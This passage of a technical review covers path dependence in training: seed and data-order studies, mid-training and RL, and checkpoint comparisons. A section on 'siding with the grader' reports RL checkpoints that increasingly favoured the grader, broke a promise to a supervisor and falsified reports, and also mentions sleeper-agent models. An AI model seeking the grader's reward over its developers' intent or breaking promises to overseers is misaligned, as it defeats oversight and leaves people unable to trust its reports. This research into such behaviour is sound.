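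Order affects the weights because each training step changes the starting point for the next. Suppose a model takes one step on batch A and one on batch B, with learning rate $\eta$. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the two gradients at the starting weights, and let the matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ describe how each gradient changes as the weights move. After the step on A, the gradient for B is no longer $g_B$ but about $g_B - \eta H_B g_A$. Working out both orders and subtracting gives

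$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

This difference is tiny for one pair of batches, but *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) explains how such differences accumulate. Their total grows in proportion to the number of steps if they all point in the same direction, and with the square root of that number if they point in random directions. After 10,000 steps, the total would be 10,000 times a single difference in the first case and about 100 times in the second. The final weights therefore nearly always depend somewhat on the order of the batches, though the mechanism the network learns may not.

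### Ten training runs of the same model

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured how much models vary by chance. They retrained five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, giving ten runs per size including the originals. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences.

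Benchmark accuracy was similar across the seeds of each size, apart from two failed runs. Simple classifiers could recover grammatical categories and other linguistic information about equally well from different runs, and most of this information appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000. The researchers also used weight statistics to sort checkpoints into five phases, which nearly every run went through in the same order.

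Individual answers were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Agreement with the original run settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options and 25% agreement by chance, that means the same answer 62.5% of the time. Two runs with almost identical accuracy could therefore differ on more than a third of the questions.

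The two failed runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, had loss spikes and sudden drops in accuracy. Their weight statistics departed from the usual sequence of phases long before accuracy fell. Because they ended with worse performance, they don't meet the test's definition of path dependence.

Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that representations remain similar across seeds, but they didn't compare one run's activations directly with another's. They found that the runs contain similar amounts of information and change at similar rates, but two runs could still store that information differently or use different circuits. Dahiya and Blondin found the temporary preference for the wrong name in all nine PolyPythias runs they checked, which is some evidence of a shared order of development.

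Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the runs' predictions directly. For each position in a text, they measured how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token were:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Models with different seeds became more alike between about steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they started to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did.

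The smallest models' predictions therefore differed about as much at the end of training as at step 0. At step 0, every model gave nearly equal probability to every token, whereas by the end the models had learned different predictions. On rare words, models ended up further apart than they began. The loss fell throughout training, so the loss curve did not reveal this divergence. Fehlauer and colleagues used only five seeds, including one of the failed 410M runs, so their results may understate how much normal runs of that size agree.

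These comparisons change the starting weights and the data order together. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines Pythia runs that varied only one of the two. In both cases, the kinds of text that contributed most and least to learning followed broadly the same pattern over training, though data order may have added slightly more variation than starting weights.

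### The same examples in a different order

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) came close to the full test with small image networks. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Without this shared final phase, the networks might have differed only because each had forgotten the digits it learned first.

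In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both at 97% or higher. Mutlu then compared the networks' activations with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks treat the same images as similar to one another. A CKA of 1 is a perfect match. The history score averages the CKA of two layers and subtracts it from 1:

$$H = 1 - \frac{\text{CKA}_1 + \text{CKA}_2}{2}$$

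The matched pairs had an average score of 0.139. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was still 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, or about 128 passes through the shared data. In another five pairs, both networks trained on all ten digits from the start, but one began with upright digits and the other with rotated ones. Their average score was 0.162, so the effect doesn't depend on learning different digits first.

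These differences didn't make one network's activations much more useful than the other's. New classifiers trained on the activations, with 500 examples per digit, differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. But the networks seemed to make different mistakes. After 10,000 shared updates, they disagreed on 2.7% of images, close to the maximum of 2.9% they would reach if they never got the same image wrong.

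Part of the explanation may be that the networks used ReLU, a function that turns every negative input into zero. A neuron that receives only negative inputs stops learning, so early training could leave some neurons permanently inactive. When Mutlu replaced ReLU with a version that lets a small signal through for negative inputs, the average score after 50,000 updates fell from 0.155 to 0.115. It fell in all five pairs, but with so few pairs the change was not statistically significant.

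Mutlu's main comparisons lack a baseline of pairs that learned the digits in the same order with different shuffles, so some of the 0.139 may be random variation. CKA also can't identify circuits, so the two networks could have used the same algorithm.

Differences like these may last because they don't affect the loss. In *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), one recurrent network learned task A and then task C, while another learned task B and then task C. The properties of the weights that affected the loss ended up the same in both networks, but properties that didn't affect it remained different. Because the networks learned different first tasks, this experiment tests the effect of training history in general, not of order alone.

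LeDoux found a much larger effect of order in models learning modular arithmetic with 9,973 numbers. The models trained on the same 0.3% of possible inputs and saw each example equally often. With a new shuffle in every epoch, test accuracy was only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs. With two orders that stayed the same in every epoch, it reached 99.5% by epochs 487 and 659, while a fourth order prevented learning altogether.

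Because final performance differed so much, this result shows that order can determine whether a model finds a solution, but not whether order can lead it to a different one that works equally well. The internal evidence is more relevant. The successful model represented numbers as waves, like the modular addition model studied by Nanda's team. The main frequency of these waves matched a regularity in the order of the examples. No single example contained this information, and the same frequency appeared with every seed tested.

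Language models usually see each piece of text only once, so the effects of a repeated order can't build up in the same way. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) tested order under more realistic conditions by training Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, with the same fixed samples of text presented in four orders. One order was random, and the others sorted samples by the age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs.

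The 14M models went through the same broad phases whatever the order of their training data, although they spent different amounts of time in each. But in models of up to 160 million parameters, random order led to a sudden late shift in which a few directions came to dominate the unembedding. This shift did not occur when the data was sorted. Sorting by verb variety also raised accuracy on one type of question construction by an average of 9 percentage points, while sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on expressions like "at most" by about 14 points.

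Most of the internal differences were small at 410 million parameters, and the advantage on questions had disappeared. Even the results for smaller models are not clear evidence of path dependence. With random order, the small models' loss got worse late in training, so the final losses didn't match. The models also didn't share a final training phase, so some differences may reflect only what each model saw last. Sorting by word frequency, for example, put more code near the start and more general web text near the end.

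Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb-variety order in a small model, which removed its late advantage in accuracy. So the direction of sorting matters, but this could be due to recency. Following every order with the same randomly shuffled text would help show whether it is.

Models can also take different routes to the same features. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) made networks either grok or learn steadily by changing the size of their starting weights. By both routes, the networks learned wave features in modular addition. In a second task, classifying states of a simulated magnet, they learned to calculate the magnet's energy by both routes.

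The features were the same, but the networks sometimes differed in how efficiently they encoded them. In modular addition, the researchers could remove more weights from some steadily trained networks before accuracy collapsed. This advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200, and it didn't occur in the magnet task. Their highest compression, 25-fold, isn't a fair comparison of two encodings of the same features, because it came from models with ten times the usual weight decay, whose wave representation was breaking down.

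### Longer pretraining and later fine-tuning

The length of pretraining can change how a model responds to later training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned different checkpoints of OLMo 1B on the same data, choosing the best learning rate for each. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. The extra pretraining reduced the tuned model's performance to about that of one pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

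The public checkpoints come from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of text they have seen. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to those models.

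They explain the result with a simple linear network that learns patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. When it learns a pattern of strength $\sigma_n$, its loss after adding noise changes by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. The second term is the benefit of knowing the pattern, and the first is the extra damage that noise can now do. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning more of them makes the network worse after noise, even though it still improves without noise.

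Springer and colleagues didn't find the decline in OLMo 7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, so the decline isn't inevitable at that amount of training. The OLMo 1B result isn't a full test of path dependence, because the checkpoints had seen different amounts of data. But it does show that a base model's benchmark scores can't predict how well it will respond to fine-tuning. Someone who compared only the 3-trillion-token base with its tuned version might attribute all the lost ability to fine-tuning, when the length of pretraining was partly responsible.

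### What a finished model records about its training order

An endpoint can contain some evidence of its training history. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on questions about 16,000 famous people, replacing each name with a random string so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about them. They divided the people into six groups and trained on one group at a time. Afterwards, they asked the model a new type of question about each string and recorded its activations.

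When the researchers projected the average activations for the six groups onto a suitable plane, the averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. Simple classifiers could tell people in the first group from people in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including people not in the classifiers' training data. Neighbouring groups were harder to separate, especially early ones. Accuracy was at chance (50%) when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together or had not been fine-tuned.

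The researchers then trained the staged model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. Accuracy fell to about 63%, still well above chance. The trace, like the differences between Mutlu's networks, may have survived because it didn't interfere with the task. They also matched the groups on activation size, confidence and other simple statistics, but none of these fully explained the result.

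The trace isn't a reliable record of when the model first learned something. Training again on an early group moved it to the most recent end of the line and sometimes reversed the order of other groups. Training on one group for 15 epochs instead of five also made it look more recent. The signal for individual training questions was much weaker, at about 60%, and disappeared after mixed training.

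To train the classifiers, Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed to know when the model had seen each of thousands of people. Outsiders usually lack this information for a released model. Because the direction was similar across separate fine-tuning runs, outsiders might be able to find it in their own run and use it to date pretraining data, but the researchers didn't test this. Their experiments used fairly artificial data and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also dated information about people, not the formation of circuits.

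### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) describes two extremes without taking a side. With high path dependence, the circuits a model learns early vary between runs, survive training and shape what it learns later. With low path dependence, later circuits often replace earlier ones, and different training paths lead to much the same result.

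If path dependence is high, a safety check halfway through training is more likely to remain valid for the finished model, and early interventions can have lasting effects. But a laboratory that copies another's method might get a model with different goals because of a small change in procedure. If path dependence is low, results should be more consistent between laboratories, but late changes could invalidate an earlier safety check.

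The evidence so far is mixed.

| Result | What varied | Path dependence it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias runs mostly share phases and accuracy | Seed | Low |
| PolyPythias runs often give different answers | Seed | High, at least for individual answers |
| Omniglot models end with CIWL | Which strategy came first | Low |
| Some BERT models never suddenly develop the grammar pattern | A temporary penalty | High |
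| Mutlu's networks keep different activations | Order of tasks | High, but without a baseline |
| Elgaar and Amiri's models differ less at 410M | Order of text | Low for larger models |
| Manning-Coe and colleagues' networks learn the same features | Size of starting weights | Low for features, sometimes high for their encoding |

Broad behaviour and general stages of learning usually vary less than individual answers and the details of activations. Training history could therefore have little effect on what a model can do but a large effect on how it does it. A researcher predicting benchmark accuracy may be able to ignore training order, but one who wants to reuse a circuit from another run should check that it exists in the new one.

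A mechanism can be consistent both over time and between runs. In all three models that Xu studied, for example, every head that became an attention sink remained one. Hebbar and Hubinger also leave open whether these kinds of consistency are opposites, though their description of the two extremes suggests that they might be, because early differences can affect the finished model only if they last.

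One reader of the post objected to a single answer for all of machine learning and suggested measuring path dependence for each training process, which seems right given these results. The reader also pointed out that low path dependence is hard to prove, since two models that agree on every test so far may still differ on the next one.

### Why one run cannot settle it

Let $M(h)$ be the final mechanism after training history $h$. Path dependence means that

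$$M(h_1) \neq M(h_2)$$

for two histories with the same data and about the same final loss. One pair of endpoints gives a researcher $M(h_1)$ and very little about $h_1$. Intermediate checkpoints fill in $h_1$, but only another run can show $M(h_2)$.

*Mode Dynamics* (2026) uses "path dependence" to mean that the effect of a weight update on a model's outputs depends on the other weights at that moment. A single run can show path dependence in this sense, which can occur even if every order of training leads to the same mechanism.

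Individual pieces of information are a partial exception. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave people random names and trained a model on different groups at different times, so they could compare early and late learning within a single run. This method needs many similar items that a researcher can assign to different stages, so it doesn't work for a circuit that forms only once in each run.

To test whether data order changes a circuit, a researcher needs several runs with each order, so that the differences between orders can be compared with the differences between seeds. Existing language-model experiments provide only parts of this design. PolyPythias has ten runs per model size, but only random shuffles of the data. Elgaar and Amiri chose the orders but used several seeds only for their 14M and 31M models, so they can't separate the effect of order from chance in their larger models.

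## What changes between a base model and its post-trained version

Developers turn a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model in several stages, each with its own data and its own measure of success. Comparing the base model with the final version lumps these stages together. If a developer uses mid-training, SFT, preference training and RL, the total change in the weights is

$$\Delta\theta = \Delta_{\text{mid}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{pref}} + \Delta_{\text{RL}}$$

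Two endpoints give only the total, while a checkpoint from the end of each stage lets a researcher calculate every term on the right.

The starting point also differs between model families. Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 base model in three stages, which Shirin Abkenar and colleagues call language acquisition, reasoning acquisition and long-context extension. A comparison therefore includes mid-training only if it starts from a checkpoint saved before it, rather than from the finished base model. Ai2 also offers Instruct, Think and RL Zero versions, so a researcher has to check which model each one started from before treating any two as "before" and "after".

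### Gains that depend on an earlier stage

The weight changes from each stage add up exactly, but their effects on performance don't. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) added a mid-training stage to seven base models with 3 billion to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens with plenty of maths, code and science. Mid-training alone raised maths scores by 15 to 40 points. Mid-training followed by RL raised the average on six reasoning tests from under 12 to between 29 and 42. Without mid-training, RL helped most of the models much less, and scores on AIME, a difficult maths competition, stayed near zero.

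Including science data in mid-training led to gains of 17 to 28 points during RL on a test of expert-level science. Changing the RL data made a difference of less than 2 points. Someone comparing checkpoints from just before and just after RL would credit RL with the whole gain, although it depended on the mid-training data. More checkpoints from the same run wouldn't correct this mistake. The researchers found the dependence by running the pipeline with different mid-training data.

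*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to pretraining. From each of several pretraining checkpoints, the researchers train three models on the same questions, one with RL, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by RL. Comparing the RL and SFT models shows the effect of the training objective. Comparing the RL model with the SFT-then-RL model shows whether RL needs SFT first. Comparing results across checkpoints shows whether these findings depend on how long the model was pretrained.

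A common reason RL fails on a weak model is that it has nothing to reinforce. In GRPO, a widely used RL method, the model answers each question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the question teaches the model nothing. With eight attempts and a probability $p$ of success on each, the chance of at least one correct answer is

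$$1-(1-p)^8$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 57%, and for $p = 0.001$ it is 0.8%. Mid-training could therefore make RL effective just by getting a model to succeed sometimes instead of almost never, even if RL then does much the same thing as it would without mid-training.

### How far the weights move

Runwal and colleagues found that mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights and RL only about 5%. Most of the RL change came in the first 200 to 400 steps, so a developer whose first RL checkpoint is at step 500 would miss nearly all of the period when the weights changed most. RL changed the activations little, with a CKA above 0.998 between the models before and after it.

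RL changed the weights by nearly the same amount, and with nearly the same sparsity, whether it started from a base model or a mid-trained one, although only the mid-trained models improved much. The size of an RL update is therefore a bad guide to how much the model learned from it. The paper's abstract calls these "identical weight changes", which is too strong if it means that RL did the same thing to both, because two updates can change the same number of weights by the same amounts but in different directions. The similarity may come partly from the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Common optimisers rescale each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so weights can move about as far on a poor learning signal as on a good one.

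The 5% figure also needs care, because very small changes can disappear when a computer stores a weight. The project page for *the path not taken* lists numerical precision among the reasons that RL updates "appear sparse". In bfloat16, a common storage format, a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so if training changes it by 0.00002, the saved value stays the same. A weight that looks unchanged in a checkpoint may therefore have changed slightly in the higher-precision copy that many developers keep during training.

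There is also evidence that endpoint comparisons work well for RL. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the change in each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece has a strength $\sigma_i$ and two directions, $u_i$ and $v_i$, with the strongest piece first. The first piece alone accounted for most of the improvement in reasoning, and it changed linearly over training. Both results held for 13 models and 10 training algorithms. Extending the line from early checkpoints made training up to 2.5 times as fast while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

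If most of the improvement lies along one line, comparing the model before and after RL captures that improvement. The comparison may miss other effects of RL, because a change that barely affects reasoning scores could be in the pieces the researchers left out. Steady growth along the line also doesn't fit well with Runwal and colleagues' finding that most of the change comes early. The piece that matters for reasoning may grow steadily while the others level off, or the runs may have differed in length. Measuring both quantities in the same run would resolve this.

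### Which features change during SFT and RL

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, tracked features during both SFT and RL. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 maths problems, once with SFT, where the models imitated complete solutions from a larger model, and once with RL, where they were rewarded for a correct final answer. Both methods improved the models' maths performance, but SFT often damaged other abilities. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL.

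Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints per run and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. They ranked the features by relative decoder norm, where 1 means only the tuned model has the feature, and kept the top 50. In SFT, many of the same features stayed in the top 50 from early on. In RL, the lists from neighbouring checkpoints barely overlapped until near the end of training. They conclude that the new features stabilise quickly in SFT, while RL keeps reorganising them.

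The SFT half of this is more convincing than the RL half. As the researchers point out, a feature's number has no meaning outside its own crosscoder. They trained a joint crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models for this reason, but they describe no way of matching features between the five checkpoints. If they compared features by number, and the numbering was unrelated, two lists of 50 drawn from a dictionary of $D$ features would share on average

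$$\frac{50 \times 50}{D}$$

features. For a dictionary of 32,768, that is 0.08, so the lists would look completely different even if the model had not changed at all.

This can't be the full explanation, because the SFT lists did overlap. Perhaps all the crosscoders started from the same random values, which would tend to keep similar features in similar places. Even then, a top-50 list would be less stable for RL, because SFT produced many features with scores close to 1 and RL produced very few. If the 50th RL feature scored 0.58 and hundreds of others scored between 0.56 and 0.58 (invented numbers), tiny differences between crosscoders would reshuffle the whole list, although no feature in the model had changed much.

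The two runs also differed in learning rate, which was 50 times higher for SFT (0.00005) than for RL (0.000001). Rates like these are normal for each method, but SFT might settle sooner just because it takes larger steps. Both runs were also short, at about 367 steps for one pass through 47,000 problems in batches of 128. That is roughly the period in which Runwal and colleagues saw most of the weight change in RL. A longer run might have shown RL features settling as well.

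As with the Pythia dictionaries, training two crosscoders on the same checkpoint from different seeds would show how much of the turnover comes from the method. A single crosscoder for all five checkpoints, like the one Ge's team built for Pythia, would avoid most of this problem.

The finding that SFT creates more features of its own than RL doesn't depend on matching checkpoints. It also appeared in the joint crosscoder and when the researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Meta had already post-trained that model, so that result shows what further training does to an assistant, not how a base model becomes one.

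### Adapting one dictionary in two orders

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic proposed another way to keep features comparable, called stage-wise model diffing. They take a sparse dictionary trained on the base model and continue training it on the new model. Each feature starts from its old direction, so they can measure how far that direction rotates.

A tuned model's activations may differ from the base model's because its weights have changed and because researchers tend to study it on new text, such as the fine-tuning data. Stage-wise diffing separates these two causes by changing the weights and the text one at a time, in both orders.

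| Order | Starting point | Middle stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Base model, ordinary text | Base model, fine-tuning text | Tuned model, fine-tuning text |
| Model first | Base model, ordinary text | Tuned model, ordinary text | Tuned model, fine-tuning text |

The step that changes only the model comes last in the text-first order and first in the model-first order. A feature that rotates a lot in this step in both orders is a good candidate for something fine-tuning changed, while one that rotates only when the text changes probably isn't. The Anthropic team tried the method on sleeper agents, which are models that developers train to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

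Despite the name, the middle stages in the table are steps in adapting the dictionary, not in training the model. The method can show that a feature probably changed because of fine-tuning, but it uses only two models, so it misses what any other endpoint comparison misses. If the two orders give different results for the same feature, that suggests a problem with the dictionary, because the models are the same in both.

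The same idea could work well with real checkpoints. A researcher could keep the text fixed and adapt one dictionary from each checkpoint to the next, which would roughly preserve the numbering that Shi and colleagues' separate crosscoders may have lost. But errors could build up, and a dictionary that starts from old features may be slow to learn new ones.

### Behaviour along an RL run

Behaviour is easier to follow than features because developers already record much of it during training. In *SciLENS* (2026), an agent learned to search scientific literature over 1,200 RL steps. Its reward climbed steadily and levelled off at around 80, but its tool use did not change steadily. It started at about 48 calls per task, dipped briefly, then went through what the researchers describe as an exploratory expansion and a final refinement for efficiency. Comparing the first and last checkpoints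 would show only the net change in tool use, and the reward curve would not show the shifts in between either.

In other cases the endpoints are enough, if the developer measures the right quantities. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent for office-type knowledge work whose training reward was its task score minus penalties for faults such as malformed tool calls. The reward rose 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task score rose 11 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half of the gain in reward came from avoiding penalties. A developer who records the reward and the task score separately can see this without intermediate checkpoints.

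Training logs can also mislead. The K2-Horizon developers warn that trends in the length of the agent's work may reflect which tasks happened to be in each batch. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on models for operations research, describes running RL first on short answers and then on longer reasoning. The prompt format and the scoring changed at the switch, so a jump in the curve there may not come from learning. Testing saved checkpoints on one fixed set of questions avoids both problems.

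The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. On a set of hard problems, the SLAI developers compared the base model, a model trained with RL only, and one trained with SFT and then RL.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.88% | 46.24% |
| RL only | 33.87% | 44.09% |
| SFT, then RL | 35.89% | 51.61% |

RL alone made the model more reliable on a single attempt but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve in eight attempts. The small drop in the last column is weak evidence of a decline, because the percentages fit a set of 93 problems, and the drop would then be only two problems. The two RL models also had different training schedules, so the last model's advantage may not be entirely due to SFT.

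### Siding with the grader

Some changes during RL may not appear in ordinary behaviour. A model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that follows whatever the grader rewards will act alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader.

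They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. For the other copy, they claimed the opposite. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate them. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If $R_1$ is the rate of double quotes in the first copy and $R_2$ the rate in the second, the gap is

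$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means the model's answers favor the grader. The documents had to set two authorities against each other because, in earlier tests with only one authority, the models answered as if everyone else agreed with it.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the gaps showed whom each model was trained to please. They mostly did, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, possibly because its training had worked least well.

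Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding habits, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from early to late checkpoints, whether the grader was paired with users, leadership or EU law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. These pairs serve as a control, because a later model that was merely better at absorbing documents should have shown larger gaps for every pair. The trend was clear and nearly steady on two of the four main evaluations, but weaker and mixed on the other two.

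The researchers also tested more serious behavior than the use of quotation marks. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can finish the work only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents claimed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents claimed the grader rewards honesty | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
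| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second task, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, perhaps because reading about honesty made honesty more prominent in general. On the late checkpoint, the rate stayed near its original level unless the documents claimed that the grader rewards honesty.

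An evaluator who tested only the late checkpoint, in a setting where the checkpoint expected honesty to be rewarded, might have found it more honest than the early one. The important comparison is how each checkpoint responds to a change in its beliefs. The evidence comes from one run, and from checkpoints that never had safety training, so it doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. All four checkpoints were taken during RL, so they can't show how much of the tendency existed before RL began.

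Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from another developer, Anthropic, that Claude Fable 5 represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. This difference grew over training, and so did unspoken reasoning about graders. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader lowered its training reward, which suggests that the model was using that representation.

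But the effect did not replicate when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RL. Olmo 3's RL differs from o3's, so the results needn't conflict. A null result could also mean that the model didn't recall the invented documents while coding, a problem Højmark's team also had on some tasks. The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so other researchers can check the result.

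### Why a trait spreads

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, gives a way to account for such changes step by step. Let $s$ be a response's score on some trait, such as whether it flatters the user, and let $T_t$ be the average score at step $t$. Let $\omega_t$ be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a response at that step. These factors average 1, because probabilities always add up to 1. The new average of the trait is the old one reweighted by $\omega_t$, so

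$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathbb{E}[\omega_t s] - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

For example, suppose 20% of responses have the trait and training makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. The others must become 0.95 times as likely, and the share with the trait rises to 24%. The covariance between having the trait and the change in likelihood is 0.04, which equals the increase in that share.

According to the equation, a trait can spread even if the reward does not favour the trait itself, because it happens to occur in responses that earn reward for another reason. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulation with a fixed list of prompts and responses. The researchers kept the rewards the same and changed which responses carried the trait. This changed the trait curves but left the reward curves identical, so the reward curve alone does not show whether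 a trait is spreading.

Adding up the steps gives

$$T_{\text{end}} - T_{\text{start}} = \sum_t \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

An endpoint comparison measures only this sum, in which opposite changes cancel, as they do for weights.

The equation holds by definition, so it can't explain why responses with the trait became more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to measure the separate training pressures behind a change, and tests it on several RL set-ups. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes, based on a toy model, that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Attention to the grader can earn reward in every environment, while a trick that works in one environment earns reward only there. With enough variety,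 reward-seeking dominates the toy model even if it starts out very rare. The o3 results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't test it, because that run didn't compare varied training with narrow training.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes an experiment that could test claims of this kind more directly. The researchers take a checkpoint from the middle of RL, edit the reward model, and continue for a few hundred steps. They predict the change in a property of the responses, such as the amount of formatting, from

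$$\Delta \mathbb{E}[f_k] \approx \eta\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_t}(f_k, r)$$

where $f_k$ is the property, $r$ is the reward, $\eta$ is the step size and $\pi_t$ is the model at that checkpoint. They need only sample responses and their scores. Length is the main trait they expect to hitchhike, because longer responses tend to contain more formatting. The prediction is local. The covariance depends on what the model currently writes, and one more bullet point adds less to a response that already has a dozen.

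### Whether the route matters in RL

In one idealised case, the history of an RL run makes no difference to the final behaviour. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The formula contains the reference model and the reward, but nothing about the order of training. Every run that reached this optimum would give the same responses with the same probabilities, though perhaps by different internal mechanisms. Real runs usually stop short of it, and some have no such penalty. Shi and colleagues, for instance, switched it off.

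Away from the optimum, small differences can grow, because in RL a model produces the responses it then learns from. A response it never gives can't earn a reward. Geodesic, a research group, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer" in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which looks at how the model's state before RL affects what RL does. In the simplest case, with two possible responses whose rewards differ by $\Delta r$, the push towards the better one is proportional to

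$$p(1-p)\,\Delta r$$

where $p$ is its current probability. The push is about 25 times as strong at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.01$. Two models with similar benchmark scores before RL could therefore move apart quickly if one of them already gives a certain kind of response fairly often.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme case, a small project in which Qwen3.5-2B chose its own reward after each answer. Zhong trained the same starting model 60 times, for 600 steps each, with the same prompts in the same order. Half the runs used one wording of the reward question and half used another. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained models ended up with very different identities and habits. They included a Party loyalist, one that professed love for the universe, and one that mostly praised its own answers.

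These runs exaggerate the effect because a model that sets its own reward also changes its training objective, whereas runs with a fixed grader would at least share one. Zhong's runs therefore don't meet the strict test for path dependence, which requires similar final performance on the same objective. They include a checkpoint evaluation every 50 steps, so researchers can look for when each pair of runs diverged.

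## Published endpoint conclusions tested against possible histories

Most published comparisons of a base model with a tuned version use no intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can still test a conclusion by describing a different training history that would have produced the same two models and asking whether the conclusion would still be true. Before that, they need to check that the method described the two endpoints correctly.

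### New features in a chat model

When Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, they took features exclusive to the chat model as signs of what it had learned in fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues tested this interpretation on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They identified two errors that can make a feature look exclusive to the chat model even when the base model also represents the same concept.

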